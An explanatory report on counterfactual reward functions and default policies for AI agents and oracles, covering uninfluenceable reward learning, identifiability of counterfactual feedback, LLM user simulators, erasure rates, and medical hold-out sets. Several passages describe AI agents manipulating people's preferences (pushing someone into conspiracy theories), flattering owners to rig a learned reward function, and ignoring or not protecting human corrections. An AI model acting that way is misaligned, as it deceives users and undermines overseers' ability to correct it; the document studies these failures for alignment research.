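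If the default policy starts to cause trouble, the user can install a program that always returns the actual reward function, as people's feedback has shaped it so far. The owner's complaint about vinegar then counts, and the robot becomes an ordinary agent that follows its latest feedback and doesn't resist new feedback. Everitt and colleagues show separately that agents of this kind have no instrumental goal to influence their reward function, as long as it is private and state-based. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, such an agent gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or touching the squares that flip the weights.

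The paper makes no formal claim about the combination, but the same grid is a good place to test it. A counterfactual agent that skips the visit to the user can push in the diamond and leave the actual weights as they were at the start, when they reward rocks and penalize diamonds. If the user then switches the agent to the actual reward function, it begins to prefer rocks, because nobody has corrected the weights. The user has to correct them before changing the program. People therefore have to keep the actual reward function correct even while the agent ignores it, because they will need it in an emergency.

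The switch also removes the agent's foresight, so the robot again takes the neighbour's ladder until somebody complains. Everitt and colleagues wanted to combine the foresight of the counterfactual design with the easy correction of the simpler one, but the agent has only one at a time.

An agent with no reason to resist a change also has no reason to protect people's ability to make it. For example, a robot that knocks the control panel off the wall while dusting loses nothing under its own objective. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a tradeoff, because agents that do take future changes into account will protect their reward function from the user as well as from accidents.

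Whether training produces the right kind of agent is uncertain. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, the method used on the career grid, may naturally produce agents that ignore future changes. Some variants of SARSA, a similar method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may instead produce agents that plan around them.

With this remedy, the robot won't fight an owner who wants to abandon the default, but it still ignores the owner's ordinary corrections. Somebody has to notice this, understand why it happens, and change the program by hand.

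### People who would have changed anyway

So far the owner's wishes have changed only because of the robot. But people also change their minds on their own, and a default policy has to allow for that.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a person a different reward function for each state of mind, written θ. The state of mind can change by itself or because of what the AI does. They call the sequence of states that would occur if the AI did nothing the natural reward evolution, and they use it to define influence. An AI's policy π influences a person if it makes some sequences more or less likely than inaction would:

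P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

Freezing a person's reward function at the start is a poor way to avoid rewarding influence, as Carroll and colleagues show with the example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. In his ordinary state of mind, Bob rates each exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI stops showing him the theories, he recovers.

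An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans three or more steps ahead, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. Freezing his initial reward function prevents this if he starts out in his ordinary state. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him that way, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him again, against his wishes at the time.

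A default of inaction does better here. Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding objective Natural Shifts Reward:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The objective scores each step by the reward function the person would probably have had by then if the AI had done nothing, so it is in effect a counterfactual reward function with inaction as the default. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the Bob imagined under inaction soon recovers, and from then on the AI has no reason to show the real Bob conspiracy content. It would still show him one last item at the first step, because the imagined Bob hasn't recovered yet.

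However, the natural course of events can be a bad standard. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but never becomes one. He would hate it if he did. If the AI does nothing, he never finds this out, so the imagined Derek keeps longing to be a poet. The AI therefore pushes the actual Derek into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates his life at −10 per step. His complaints don't affect its score, for the same reason that the complaint about the vinegar didn't.

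A default of inaction also rules out help that people would later be glad of. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants it, even for her tired self. Carroll and colleagues gave this example the same numbers as Bob's, so any formula that uses only those numbers must treat the two cases alike. A default of inaction protects Bob from the conspiracy theories but also leaves Diana on the sofa. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. To get that, the designers have to judge which changes in a person are legitimate, because this can't be derived from the mathematics.

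Carroll and colleagues tried to make inaction safer by adding constraints. One constraint forbids the AI to alter the natural course of the person's preferences. In most of their examples, doing nothing is then the only optimal policy. Another constraint allows a policy only if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as inaction. This would stop the AI from trapping Derek in a life he hates, but for Bob and Diana, inaction is again the only policy that passes. Carroll's 2022 paper on recommenders describes a similar drawback. Any list of safe changes is likely to be incomplete, so the method will also penalise some harmless policies.

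Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice, and they advise more caution about influence where defining it is especially hard. They conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can either be conservative and favour inaction, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong.

Suppose the chatbot therapist that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users had silence as its default policy. Some gamblers would have quit within a year anyway, so the therapist would come to be judged by the standards of people who had quit. Others would have kept gambling and wanting encouragement, so the therapist would score well by encouraging them. A silent default would therefore work worst for the people who most need a therapist.

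## How can anyone know what feedback would have been given?

An oracle's operators can observe the default policy directly by erasing answers at random, but the owner of a household robot has no such option. If the robot rearranged her kitchen cupboards this morning, its score depends on what she would have said if it had waited beside her instead, which nobody will ever observe.

"The feedback under the default policy" can mean two things. One is an average, such as the share of owners who would give a thumbs-up if their robot waited. A manufacturer can measure this by making the robots wait in a random sample of homes, or estimate it by reweighting records collected under another policy. It can also calculate the average for a narrower group, such as owners with small children.

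The other quantity is the feedback one owner would have given on one particular morning if her robot had waited. In fact, it rearranged the cupboards and she gave it a thumbs-down. We can't observe this quantity directly in any experiment, because her morning happens only once. Shpitser and Pearl (2012) give a medical version in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*. No trial can show how many deaths among treated patients the treatment caused, because the same person can't both receive it and go without.

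### Two owners with identical statistics

An indifferent owner might flip a coin each morning and approve of the robot on heads, whatever it does. A contrary owner might flip the same coin but reverse the result if the robot acts.

| Coin | Indifferent owner, robot waits | Indifferent owner, robot acts | Contrary owner, robot waits | Contrary owner, robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Approves | Approves | Approves | Disapproves |
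| Tails | Disapproves | Disapproves | Disapproves | Approves |

Both owners approve half the time, whether the robot waits or acts. If the coin stays hidden, even a million randomised trials would not show which owner the robot has. But suppose the robot acted and got a thumbs-up. The indifferent owner would certainly have approved of waiting too, while the contrary owner would certainly have disapproved of it.

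The difference affects what the robot should do next. Suppose an afternoon of gardening scores +1 or −1, depending on the comment the owner would have made under the default policy, and staying indoors scores 0. The robot acts in the morning, then gardens only if she approved. It averages +0.5 with the indifferent owner and −0.5 with the contrary owner.

Shpitser and Pearl use this pattern to prove that data can't settle a question. They find two models that predict the same results for every possible experiment but give different answers to the question. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a paper about systems that predict the results of actions, gives a version with a continuous outcome instead of a coin, and proves that neither more data nor a larger model would determine the answer. Having the model generate its own hidden noise doesn't help either, because one can relabel the noise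 separately for each action without changing any prediction that could be checked against data.

Simulating people doesn't establish what feedback a real person would have given. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) says a big advantage of simulated survey respondents is that researchers can always observe the same subject with and without a treatment. An engineer can likewise run a simulated owner twice with the same coin and find out whether she is indifferent or contrary. But this only shows how the simulator works, and the real owner may be the other kind.

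### Which questions can experiments settle?

Shpitser and Pearl worked out a test that applies to any causal graph without loops. It determines whether the results of all possible experiments would be enough to answer a given question.

1. Draw a copy of the graph for each world the question mentions. The copies share their hidden background facts, as in a twin network.
2. Merge any variables that must be the same in different copies, such as the weather, which the robot can't affect.
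3. Sort the remaining variables that bear on the question into clusters. Two variables belong together if a chain of hidden common causes links them.
4. Look for a conflict, meaning that one cluster depends directly on some variable having a particular value, while the same cluster also involves that variable at a different value.

Experiments can settle the question without further assumptions only if there is no conflict. In that case, Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm gives the formula.

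In the robot's case, the owner's mood affects both her actual comment and the one she would have made, so both comments belong to the same cluster. The robot's action directly affects both comments, but it is "act" in one world and "wait" in the other, which is a conflict.

Leaving her actual comment out of the question makes it answerable, as long as the robot has only two options. Suppose 40% of robots choose to wait, and 80% of their owners approve. In a trial that makes every robot wait, 50% of owners approve. Write *x* for the approval that waiting would have got from owners whose robots chose to act. Then

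0.5 = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × *x*

so *x* is 30%. The manufacturer now knows something about a world that didn't happen, but only for owners whose robots acted, taken as a group. It still can't say what the owners who gave a thumbs-down would have said.

Further assumptions can make that question answerable too. If acting never turns approval into disapproval, there are no contrary owners, and since the two averages are equal, every owner would have given the same answer either way. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classifies this kind of "no harm" condition as an assumption rather than a possible trial, because no trial can check it directly. Shpitser and Pearl also note that data can settle every counterfactual in a linear system, where effects add up.

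Averages far from 50% also make it easier to infer what feedback an owner would have given. If 95% of owners approve of acting and 90% approve of waiting, at least 85% must approve of both, so an owner who approved of acting would have approved of waiting with a probability between 89% and 95%. When both averages are 50%, that probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. An individual owner's answer is hardest to infer when owners' reactions vary most, which is also when a robot most needs information about its own owner.

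The statistician A. P. Dawid argued in 2000 that people should avoid counterfactuals because nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that some can be tested, and that it takes careful analysis to find out which ones, or what extra assumptions the others need.

### Infer, change, predict

The standard way to compute a counterfactual has three steps: infer the background facts from what happened, change the action, and predict again. Suppose there are two kinds of owner, and these are their chances of giving a thumbs-up:

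| Owner | Share of owners | Robot rearranges the cupboards | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| Relaxed | 60% | 80% | 50% |

The robot rearranged the cupboards and got a thumbs-down. The first step is to infer what kind of owner it has, using Bayes' rule:

P(particular | thumbs-down) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

Next, change the action from rearranging to waiting, and leave the owner as she is. Then predict her response:

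0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.65

She would have given a thumbs-up with 65% probability. The average for all owners is 58%, so her complaint about the cupboards is mild evidence that she would have liked the robot to wait.

Even among particular owners, some give a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down, perhaps because of how they slept. This calculation treats the owner's mood on the imagined morning as unrelated to her mood on the real one, but she would have slept just as badly if the robot had waited. If the moods that make owners harsh about cupboards also make them harsh about waiting, keeping her mood fixed lowers the answer to 50%. If those moods make them kinder about waiting, the answer can be as high as 83%. All of these answers are consistent with the table.

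The algorithm that Everitt and colleagues published for the counterfactual reward function samples chance events again, carrying over only the first state of the world and the reward function the user has in mind. This is arguably the better choice, since few people would want a robot's goals to depend on how its owner slept. But somebody has to decide what belongs to the owner and what counts as chance, and some things, such as a baby asleep upstairs, could be either.

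### Does the design avoid modelling the user?

An agent that learns the user's intended reward function directly needs a likelihood, a rule that gives the probability of each comment for each thing the user might want. Nobody observes what the user wants, so the agent can't learn this rule from data, and the designers have to write it. Everitt and colleagues claim that the counterfactual design "avoids the likelihood specification problem", provided that the reward function results from stable mechanisms that the agent can learn and that work the same way in the actual and the imagined world.

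Their own algorithm doesn't avoid it. Its inputs include a prior over the reward functions the user might intend and a model that predicts, for each of those functions and each policy, how the implemented reward function will change in response to feedback. The direct learner's algorithm takes the same kinds of input, and Everitt and colleagues label its predictive model "aka likelihood".

A weaker version of the claim holds up. If some users want diamonds but always press the button for rocks, a direct learner has to account for this mistake. The counterfactual agent only has to predict button presses, which a machine can record. It can be wrong about what users want, as long as it sorts them into groups that behave alike.

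To learn those groups from data, the agent needs records of the same people under both the default policy and other policies, and those people must not change in between. If the contrary owner flips her coin only once a week, the robot can wait on Monday, act on Tuesday and notice that her verdict reversed. But it can't learn what she is like from any amount of data if she flips the coin every morning.

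Stability is also least likely to hold where the design matters most. If the agent finds a new way to flatter people, there are no records of how owners comment when flattered that way. Everitt and colleagues object that a likelihood that assumes rational users doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with. A model learned only from homes without tampering has the same weakness.

### When the estimate is learned

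A trained program would probably estimate the imagined feedback, and some of its estimates would be wrong. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate favours plans that the program overrates. Suppose 100 plans are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 3.9. Considering more plans increases the error in the highest estimate, while the chosen plan is still worth 0.

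An agent can exploit errors in any learned reward function by steering towards states that the function overrates. With a counterfactual reward function, it may also be able to steer the evidence. Suppose half of all owners are easy to please, and imagined feedback from them leads to higher rewards. One network predicts owners' comments, and correctly forecasts that nine in ten flattered owners of either kind will praise the robot. Another network infers what kind of owner the robot has. Its makers trained it in homes without flattery, where three-quarters of the owners who praised the robot were easy to please, and only a quarter of those who complained. If the robot flatters its owner, the probability it can expect the second network to give for "easy to please" is

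0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

The true probability is still 0.5, but flattery now raises the AI's score. The learning process was uninfluenceable in theory, but the mismatch between the two networks has made it riggable.

The algorithm that Everitt and colleagues published uses the same probability model to predict the owner's comments and to learn from them. Even if that model is wrong, conservation of expected evidence means the robot can't expect flattery to shift its beliefs about the owner in a particular direction. Engineers who replace the model with separately trained parts lose this protection. They could instead stop the inference program from reading any comments made after the robot starts acting, but then the robot would learn nothing from its owner's actual reactions.

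### Can a language model stand in for the user?

The obvious way to estimate what somebody would have said is to use a language model. Williams and colleagues used one to simulate the users in their manipulation experiment. For the counterfactual design, engineers could give it everything they know about the owner and ask how she would react to a robot that waits.

Early results were encouraging. One research team simulated over 1,000 people using two-hour interviews, and another simulated over 2,000 people using their answers to more than 500 questions. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% and 88% as accurately, respectively, as the people matched their own answers when asked again.

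*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested the second set of simulations on 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. It scored accuracy from 0 to 1 by how close each answer was to the real person's. The simulations scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic facts such as age, sex and income, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. For a typical question, the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulations was about 0.20.

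A program can predict people's answers accurately while knowing little about them as individuals, because people agree on many things and the average answer is usually close. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) subtracted the average answer to each question and checked how well language models predicted what was left. In four datasets, the predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the remaining variation. Giving the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the models in all four.

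People don't always repeat their answers, so no model could score 100%. In one of the datasets, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation around the average was stable and the rest was noise. The language model explained about 5% of the variation, so most of what it missed was stable.

More information about each person helped only a little. In the dataset from Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.1% of the variation with no description of the person, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better with the full record. Fine-tuning on people's answers made the predictions more varied but worse at telling individuals apart. The models did best on people's support for policies and explained almost none of the variation on most other questions.

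People's own earlier answers were a far better guide than the language model, recovering 58% of the stable variation specific to each question, compared with about 10%. If the robot has waited beside its owner before, what she said then is probably the best available evidence of what she would say now.

Answering a survey is very different from reacting to an AI. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers of an AI service agent in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. On a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance to real users, the best model scored 76, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The simulated customers were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly where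 a person would have objected. They also rated the agent too generously, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18% of the scale.

This bias matters for a default policy because complaints are often the most useful feedback. If the simulated owner is too polite to mention that the robot is in her way, the reward function won't reflect that she minds. Checking one simulator against another may not reveal the bias. In *GAUGE* (2026), simulated users expressed satisfaction with agents that had failed at their tasks, and still did so when the researchers switched to a simulator from a different company.

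All these tests compare simulated answers with answers that real people gave. Passing them is "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for generating counterfactuals, according to *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026). The simulator must also correctly predict how a person's answer changes when the situation changes. The simulations built from 500 answers reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

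In a physical system, we can estimate what a different action would have led to by adjusting the outcome we observed, and this might seem to work for people too. *Counterfactual World Models* estimates where a boat steering through a hidden current would have ended up on a different heading. It starts from the boat's actual final position and adds the predicted difference between where the two headings lead. In four simulated environments, this raised the share of variation explained from 38–46% to 86–96%.

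For feedback, the same method would start from the owner's actual rating. Suppose owners give an average of 6 out of 10 when the robot rearranges the cupboards and 5 when it waits, and this owner gave 8 for rearranging. The estimate of her rating for waiting is 8 + 5 − 6 = 7. This is right only if she would also rate waiting two points above average.

Ahn and colleagues' results suggest that people are rarely so consistent. In the dataset with repeated questions, a general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6.4 of the 61 percentage points that were stable, and the other 54.8 were specific to the question. Survey questions differ from a robot's actions, but if people react to robots in a similar way, this owner's view of her cupboards is weak evidence of how she would have felt about a robot waiting beside her.

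## What does the design cost in learning?

The most reliable way to learn how people respond to the default policy is to run it occasionally. But people go without the AI's help while the default policy is running. With a counterfactual oracle, for example, someone's question goes unanswered in every episode in which its answer is erased.

If the random draw erases a share ε of episodes, collecting n training examples takes n/ε episodes on average. At ε = 1%, 5,000 examples take an average of 500,000 episodes, with a standard deviation of about 7,000. An ordinary oracle that learned from every answer would need only 5,000 episodes.

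The operators can shorten the wait by asking several questions in each episode, which Armstrong and O'Rourke allow. With ten unrelated questions at a time, 50,000 episodes are enough. Ten questions about the same company would help less, because one scandal could make all ten forecasts wrong.

The oracle earns nothing in read episodes, so its average reward is only ε times its average score. Engineers can correct this by dividing the reward by ε:

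R = I_E × S / ε

As before, I_E is 1 in an erased episode and 0 otherwise, and S is the score. The average reward is now right, whatever the value of ε:

𝔼[R] = ε × 𝔼[S | E] / ε = 𝔼[S | E]

But the second moment, which is the average of the squared reward, grows as ε shrinks:

𝔼[R²] = ε × 𝔼[S² | E] / ε² = 𝔼[S² | E] / ε

For example, if ε is 1%, an oracle that scores exactly 1 in every erased episode gets a reward of 100 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The average reward is 1, but the second moment is 100. An engineer who estimated the average from 10,000 episodes would typically be off by about 0.1, even though the score never varies.

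The operators can avoid this noise because they know which episodes the draw erased. The training program can skip the episodes that were read, as it did in the experiment with 26 companies, which removes the need to divide by ε. Training still has to wait for enough erased episodes.

### How many answers should the draw erase?

A simple model gives a rough answer. Let T be the number of times people will use the oracle and v the loss from each unread answer. Suppose that after n examples, errors in the oracle's answers cost k/n per use on average. The total cost is then about

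nv + Tk/n

Strictly, people read only T − n answers, but allowing for this lowers the total by k whatever n is, so the best n stays the same. One more erased episode adds v to the cost and saves about Tk/n². The two are equal when

n = √(Tk/v)

For a million uses, with k = 100 and v = 1, the best number is 10,000 erased episodes, or 1% of the total.

| Erased episodes | Cost of unread answers | Cost of errors | Total |
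|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 |

Operators who aren't sure of k should choose a high estimate, because erasing 5,000 too many answers adds about 1,700 to the total, while erasing 5,000 too few adds 5,000.

Because of the square root, the best share falls as the oracle gets more use. It is 0.1% with 100 million uses and 10% with 10,000. The design's disadvantage is therefore small for an oracle that answers huge numbers of similar questions, but large for one that people consult occasionally about something important.

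The formula assumes that all the training comes first. If the operators erase the first 10,000 answers and publish the rest, they lose the 20,000 shown in the table. If they spread the same number of erasures evenly over the million uses, they lose about 65,000, because people spend a long time relying on a poorly trained oracle. This assumes people ignore the oracle until it has learned from 100 examples, when its answers first become useful. But erasing only the first answers would let the system distinguish training cases from the rest. A sensible schedule would erase most answers at first, then lower the rate but keep it above zero.

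The model also leaves out the delay before the outcome is known. If people ask 10,000 questions a day about prices three months ahead, the oracle gives about 900,000 answers before it receives its first score. In a read episode, the operators can start a new episode as soon as they have shut the oracle down, but an erased episode stays open until the outcome is known.

Rare questions are another difficulty, because k/n applies only if every example is useful for every question. A type of question that comes up once in 10,000 uses will appear in only about one of the 10,000 erased episodes. The loss v also varies, since erasing a flood warning does far more harm than erasing a forecast about films. Operators could set a lower erasure rate for floods, provided they fix it before the oracle answers, but the oracle would then learn most slowly about the questions where a mistake does the most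 harm.

Finally, examples go out of date as the world changes. Those from five years ago may describe a market that no longer exists, so the operators have to keep erasing answers for as long as people use the oracle.

### Patients without a risk score

Medicine has a close counterpart to the erased episode. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding a medical risk score from some patients so that statisticians can update it safely. Its main example is ASPRE, which uses ultrasound scans in early pregnancy to estimate a woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. The score helps doctors decide who should take aspirin to prevent the condition.

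The score needs updating as the population changes, but by then its use has altered the outcomes it is meant to predict. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a deliberately exaggerated example. Under ordinary care, 60% of women with certain scan results develop pre-eclampsia. The score flags these women, nearly all of them take aspirin, and only 2% fall ill. If statisticians refit the score to those records, it rates the same women as low-risk. This falsely reassures doctors, and the risk rises to perhaps 70%, higher than it was without a score.

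To avoid this, the hospital chooses a random group of patients, called the hold-out set, and calculates no score for them. Doctors treat them according to their usual practice, and statisticians fit the next version of the score to these patients' outcomes. This is the counterfactual oracle's method with "provide no score" as the default policy. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace the hold-out set, because they may differ from other patients in the ways that led their doctors not to treat them.

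If n of N patients are in the hold-out set, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from n examples. The trade-off is the same as for the oracle. When k₂(n) falls in proportion to 1/n, the best n again grows with the square root of N.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare using hold-out sets with never updating the score and with refitting it to everyone's records. They measure excess harm, which is the harm beyond what would occur with a perfectly accurate score. If the risks drift gradually and unpredictably, excess harm under either alternative grows at least in proportion to the population size, N. With hold-out sets and suitably frequent updates, it can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). A population 1,000 times larger could then have 100 times the excess harm, instead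 of at least 1,000 times.

The ASPRE example uses a hypothetical region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years, or 400,000 pregnancies per version. The best hold-out set contains 12,684 women, about 3% of the total. A woman in it has a 2.354% chance of pre-eclampsia, compared with 2.034% for a woman whose doctor sees the updated score. Withholding the score therefore causes about 41 extra cases over five years. The expected total is 8,177 cases, roughly 1,200 fewer than if no doctor had the score.

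These figures are illustrative. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues didn't have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data designed to resemble it to estimate how quickly the score improves. They also assumed that doctors would give aspirin to the 10% of women at highest risk. The exact size of the set matters little, though. A second estimation method put the best size at 13,313, with almost the same number of cases. Like the simple model for the oracle, their analysis suggests that it is better to make the set too large than too small.

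### Who goes without?

The 41 extra cases would happen to particular women, whose doctors could have used a better tool. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that this looks "ethically tenuous", but argue that a hold-out set confines the harm to a small group, while every alternative they considered makes the score less accurate for everyone. They accept that in some settings it would be wrong to deny the score to even one patient, so doctors there have to use a less accurate one. Withholding a score is easier to justify for a condition like tooth decay, where ordinary practice often works well and mistakes are not life-threatening.

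Chislett, Aslett and colleagues examine the objection in more detail in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024). Doctors have a duty to do their best for each patient, which means using an accurate score when one is available. But if they always use it, nobody can update it safely, and later patients suffer. Patients in a hold-out set can still have any treatment available to others, and lose only the information that might have led their doctor to suggest it.

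A score trained on volunteers may work badly for other patients, because volunteers differ from them, and may work worst for groups that rarely volunteer. Asking for volunteers seems fairer, but Chislett and colleagues also worry that patients might feel pressure to take part, and they don't think consent justifies serious harm. They conclude that a representative hold-out set requires random selection, even though ethics may require the patients' consent.

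Another option is to withhold the score from whole hospitals or districts, randomly chosen. Doctors there can still give every patient the best care available to them, but care then depends on where people live, and the chosen places may not be typical. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues see an advantage in separating doctors who use the score from those who don't, because a doctor who has used it for years may have learned how it behaves and may apply that knowledge to patients without one.

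An AI company would face the same choice. If it asked for owners willing to live with a robot that only stands and waits, the volunteers would probably be unusually patient, and their feedback wouldn't be representative of other owners'. There is mostly no ethical difficulty when the product is low-stakes. Chislett and colleagues say hold-out sets may be trivial to set up for a system that predicts which advertisements people will click.

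### Feedback from the wrong places

An agent that acts affects which situations arise, unlike an oracle that only answers the questions it is given. The default policy may produce plenty of feedback about situations it reaches but almost none about those an optimised policy reaches, which is known as the coverage problem.

One remedy is importance weighting, which counts a record more heavily if the optimised policy would produce it more often than the default did. If the default uses vinegar on one morning in 1,000 and the optimised policy uses it every morning, each vinegar record gets a weight of 1,000. The weighted average is then correct, but 10,000 mornings under the default include only about ten with vinegar, so the estimate is based on about ten comments.

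Long sequences make this much worse. Suppose the optimised policy always makes the same ten choices in a row, and the default makes each of them half the time. Only one episode in 1,024 matches, so 10,000 episodes again supply about ten useful records. Weighting is impossible if the default never makes one of the choices, such as reaching for the vinegar when the default is to walk to the owner and wait.

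Language models are a more promising case, because they give every possible reply a nonzero probability. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this fact to correct a learned reward function. In ordinary training, people compare pairs of replies written by an initial model. Engineers train a reward model on those comparisons, then train the language model to score well with it. The initial model is much like a default policy, since it produces the replies that people judge.

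As training goes on, the language model's replies become less like those the reward model learned from. The reward model's scores keep rising, but the replies stop improving or get worse. Ackermann and colleagues show that more comparisons from the initial model may not solve this. If the reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, the best fit to the old replies will usually differ from the best fit to the new ones, even with unlimited data.

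Their method retrains the reward model on the same comparisons, but gives each pair of replies the weight

w = [π_now(a) × π_now(b)] / [π_start(a) × π_start(b)]

where a and b are the two replies, and π_now and π_start are their probabilities under the current and initial models. The engineers then train the language model on the corrected reward model and repeat the process once or twice. Nobody has to write new replies or judge them.

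Ackermann and colleagues also bound the error of the corrected reward model. For typical reward models, the bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is ten times bigger, achieving the same bound requires 100 times as many comparisons.

In a summarisation task, a billion-parameter model's summaries beat reference summaries in 62.9% of comparisons after ordinary training and 73.6% after training with the corrected method, averaged over three runs. The gains were smaller in a chatbot task. For instance, a somewhat larger model's win rate rose from 66.1% to 69.5%.

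It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the weighting. Large weights make estimates unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising them to the power of 0.001. That turns a weight of a million into about 1.014, so all comparisons count almost equally. They also penalised the model for drifting from its version at the end of the previous stage, rather than from its initial version, as is usual. In a separate single run, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%, changing the penalty alone raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from the changed penalty.

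The judge in these tests was a larger reward model, or in one experiment a small GPT model, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the summaries. The method also requires the exact probability of each reply under the initial model. Engineers can calculate this for a language model they own, but not for old feedback from unknown sources.

Reweighting also lets the agent influence its reward function, which the design is supposed to prevent. The comparisons still come from the initial model, but the agent's current policy now affects how much each one counts. An agent that planned across several stages could gain by acting in ways that raised the rewards it would get from the next reward function. The training used by Ackermann and colleagues doesn't directly reward this, because each stage treats its reward model as fixed.

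### Simulating two worlds

An agent can simulate the default policy instead of carrying it out, which avoids depriving people of its help but takes more computation. In the planning procedure that Everitt and colleagues published, this simulation starts from the agent's first day. A household robot that has worked for three years and plans ten days ahead therefore has to simulate 1,105 days under the default policy, compared with ten days of the actual world.

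A planner could share much of this work between plans. The owner's feedback under the default policy depends on what she is like, not on which plan the robot is considering. Suppose the robot weighs 1,000 plans and has 50 hypotheses about its owner. A naive program would simulate 50,000 histories. A better one would simulate 50, keep the resulting reward functions and use them to score every plan. Each plan would change only how much weight the hypotheses receive.

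Retraining the reward function after every piece of imagined feedback could take more computing power than simulating the feedback. Ackermann and colleagues faced a similar problem. In theory, they needed a new reward model after every change to the language model, but that would have taken too much computing power, so they retrained it only after every 100,000 training samples. A counterfactual oracle doesn't need to simulate feedback or retrain a reward function on it, because the outcome in an erased episode comes from the real world.

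Learning from fewer simulations would also help. In *Where Should Learning Live?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse a related problem, in which a language-model system repeatedly chooses among K settings, such as different prompts. Earlier choices can affect later results, for example through code left in a shared workspace. Under full counterfactual feedback, the system learns after every round how each setting would have performed had it been used from the start. This takes K evaluations per round. A probe, as Kim and colleagues call it, requires less computation because it tests only one randomly chosen setting.

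They bound the system's regret, meaning its extra loss compared with the best single setting. If earlier choices have no lasting effect and the system starts with no preference among the settings, the bounds over T rounds are

- full feedback: √(T × ln K / 2)
- one probe per round: √(2K × T × ln K)

The bound for probes is 2√K times larger. With K = 100 settings, a system that probes needs 400 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average loss, and performs four times as many evaluations in total. Probing therefore spreads the evaluations over more rounds without reducing the number needed for a given guarantee. The gap narrows when past choices have lasting effects, because both bounds then include the same extra term. If those effects last 50 rounds, the bound for probes is about 1.4 times larger.

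These are upper limits, and actual losses may be much lower. In the researchers' tests on database questions, learning from full feedback did best on average, and learning from one probe per round did about as well as learning only from the settings in use.

The analysis doesn't deal with influence over people, but it suggests what comparing many policies by their imagined feedback might require. A counterfactual reward function needs feedback under only one alternative, the default policy, so it avoids the factor of K. Probes also have to be independent of what the deployed system does, and each one needs a separate history in which the tested setting was in use throughout. Engineers can create these histories for a code workspace by copying it, which they can't do with a household.

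### Does pre-training help?

Engineers usually start with a language model pre-trained on a large amount of text, which should reduce the number of erased episodes an oracle needs. In the simple model, pre-training lowers k. If it removes nine-tenths of the error cost, the best number of erased episodes falls from 10,000 to about 3,200, and the total cost falls from 20,000 to about 6,300. To halve the number of erased episodes, pre-training has to remove three-quarters of the error cost.

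Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest similar ways to hold out fewer patients in medicine. Statisticians could combine the latest hold-out set with earlier ones, or learn something from patients whose doctors did see a score. The researchers leave both ideas for future work and don't estimate how many fewer patients would be held out.

Ordinary data may not show what would happen under the default policy. If engineers pre-trained the network from the 26-company experiment on published forecasts until they came true, it would learn the self-confirming predictions, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change them. Records from before the oracle existed don't solve the problem either.

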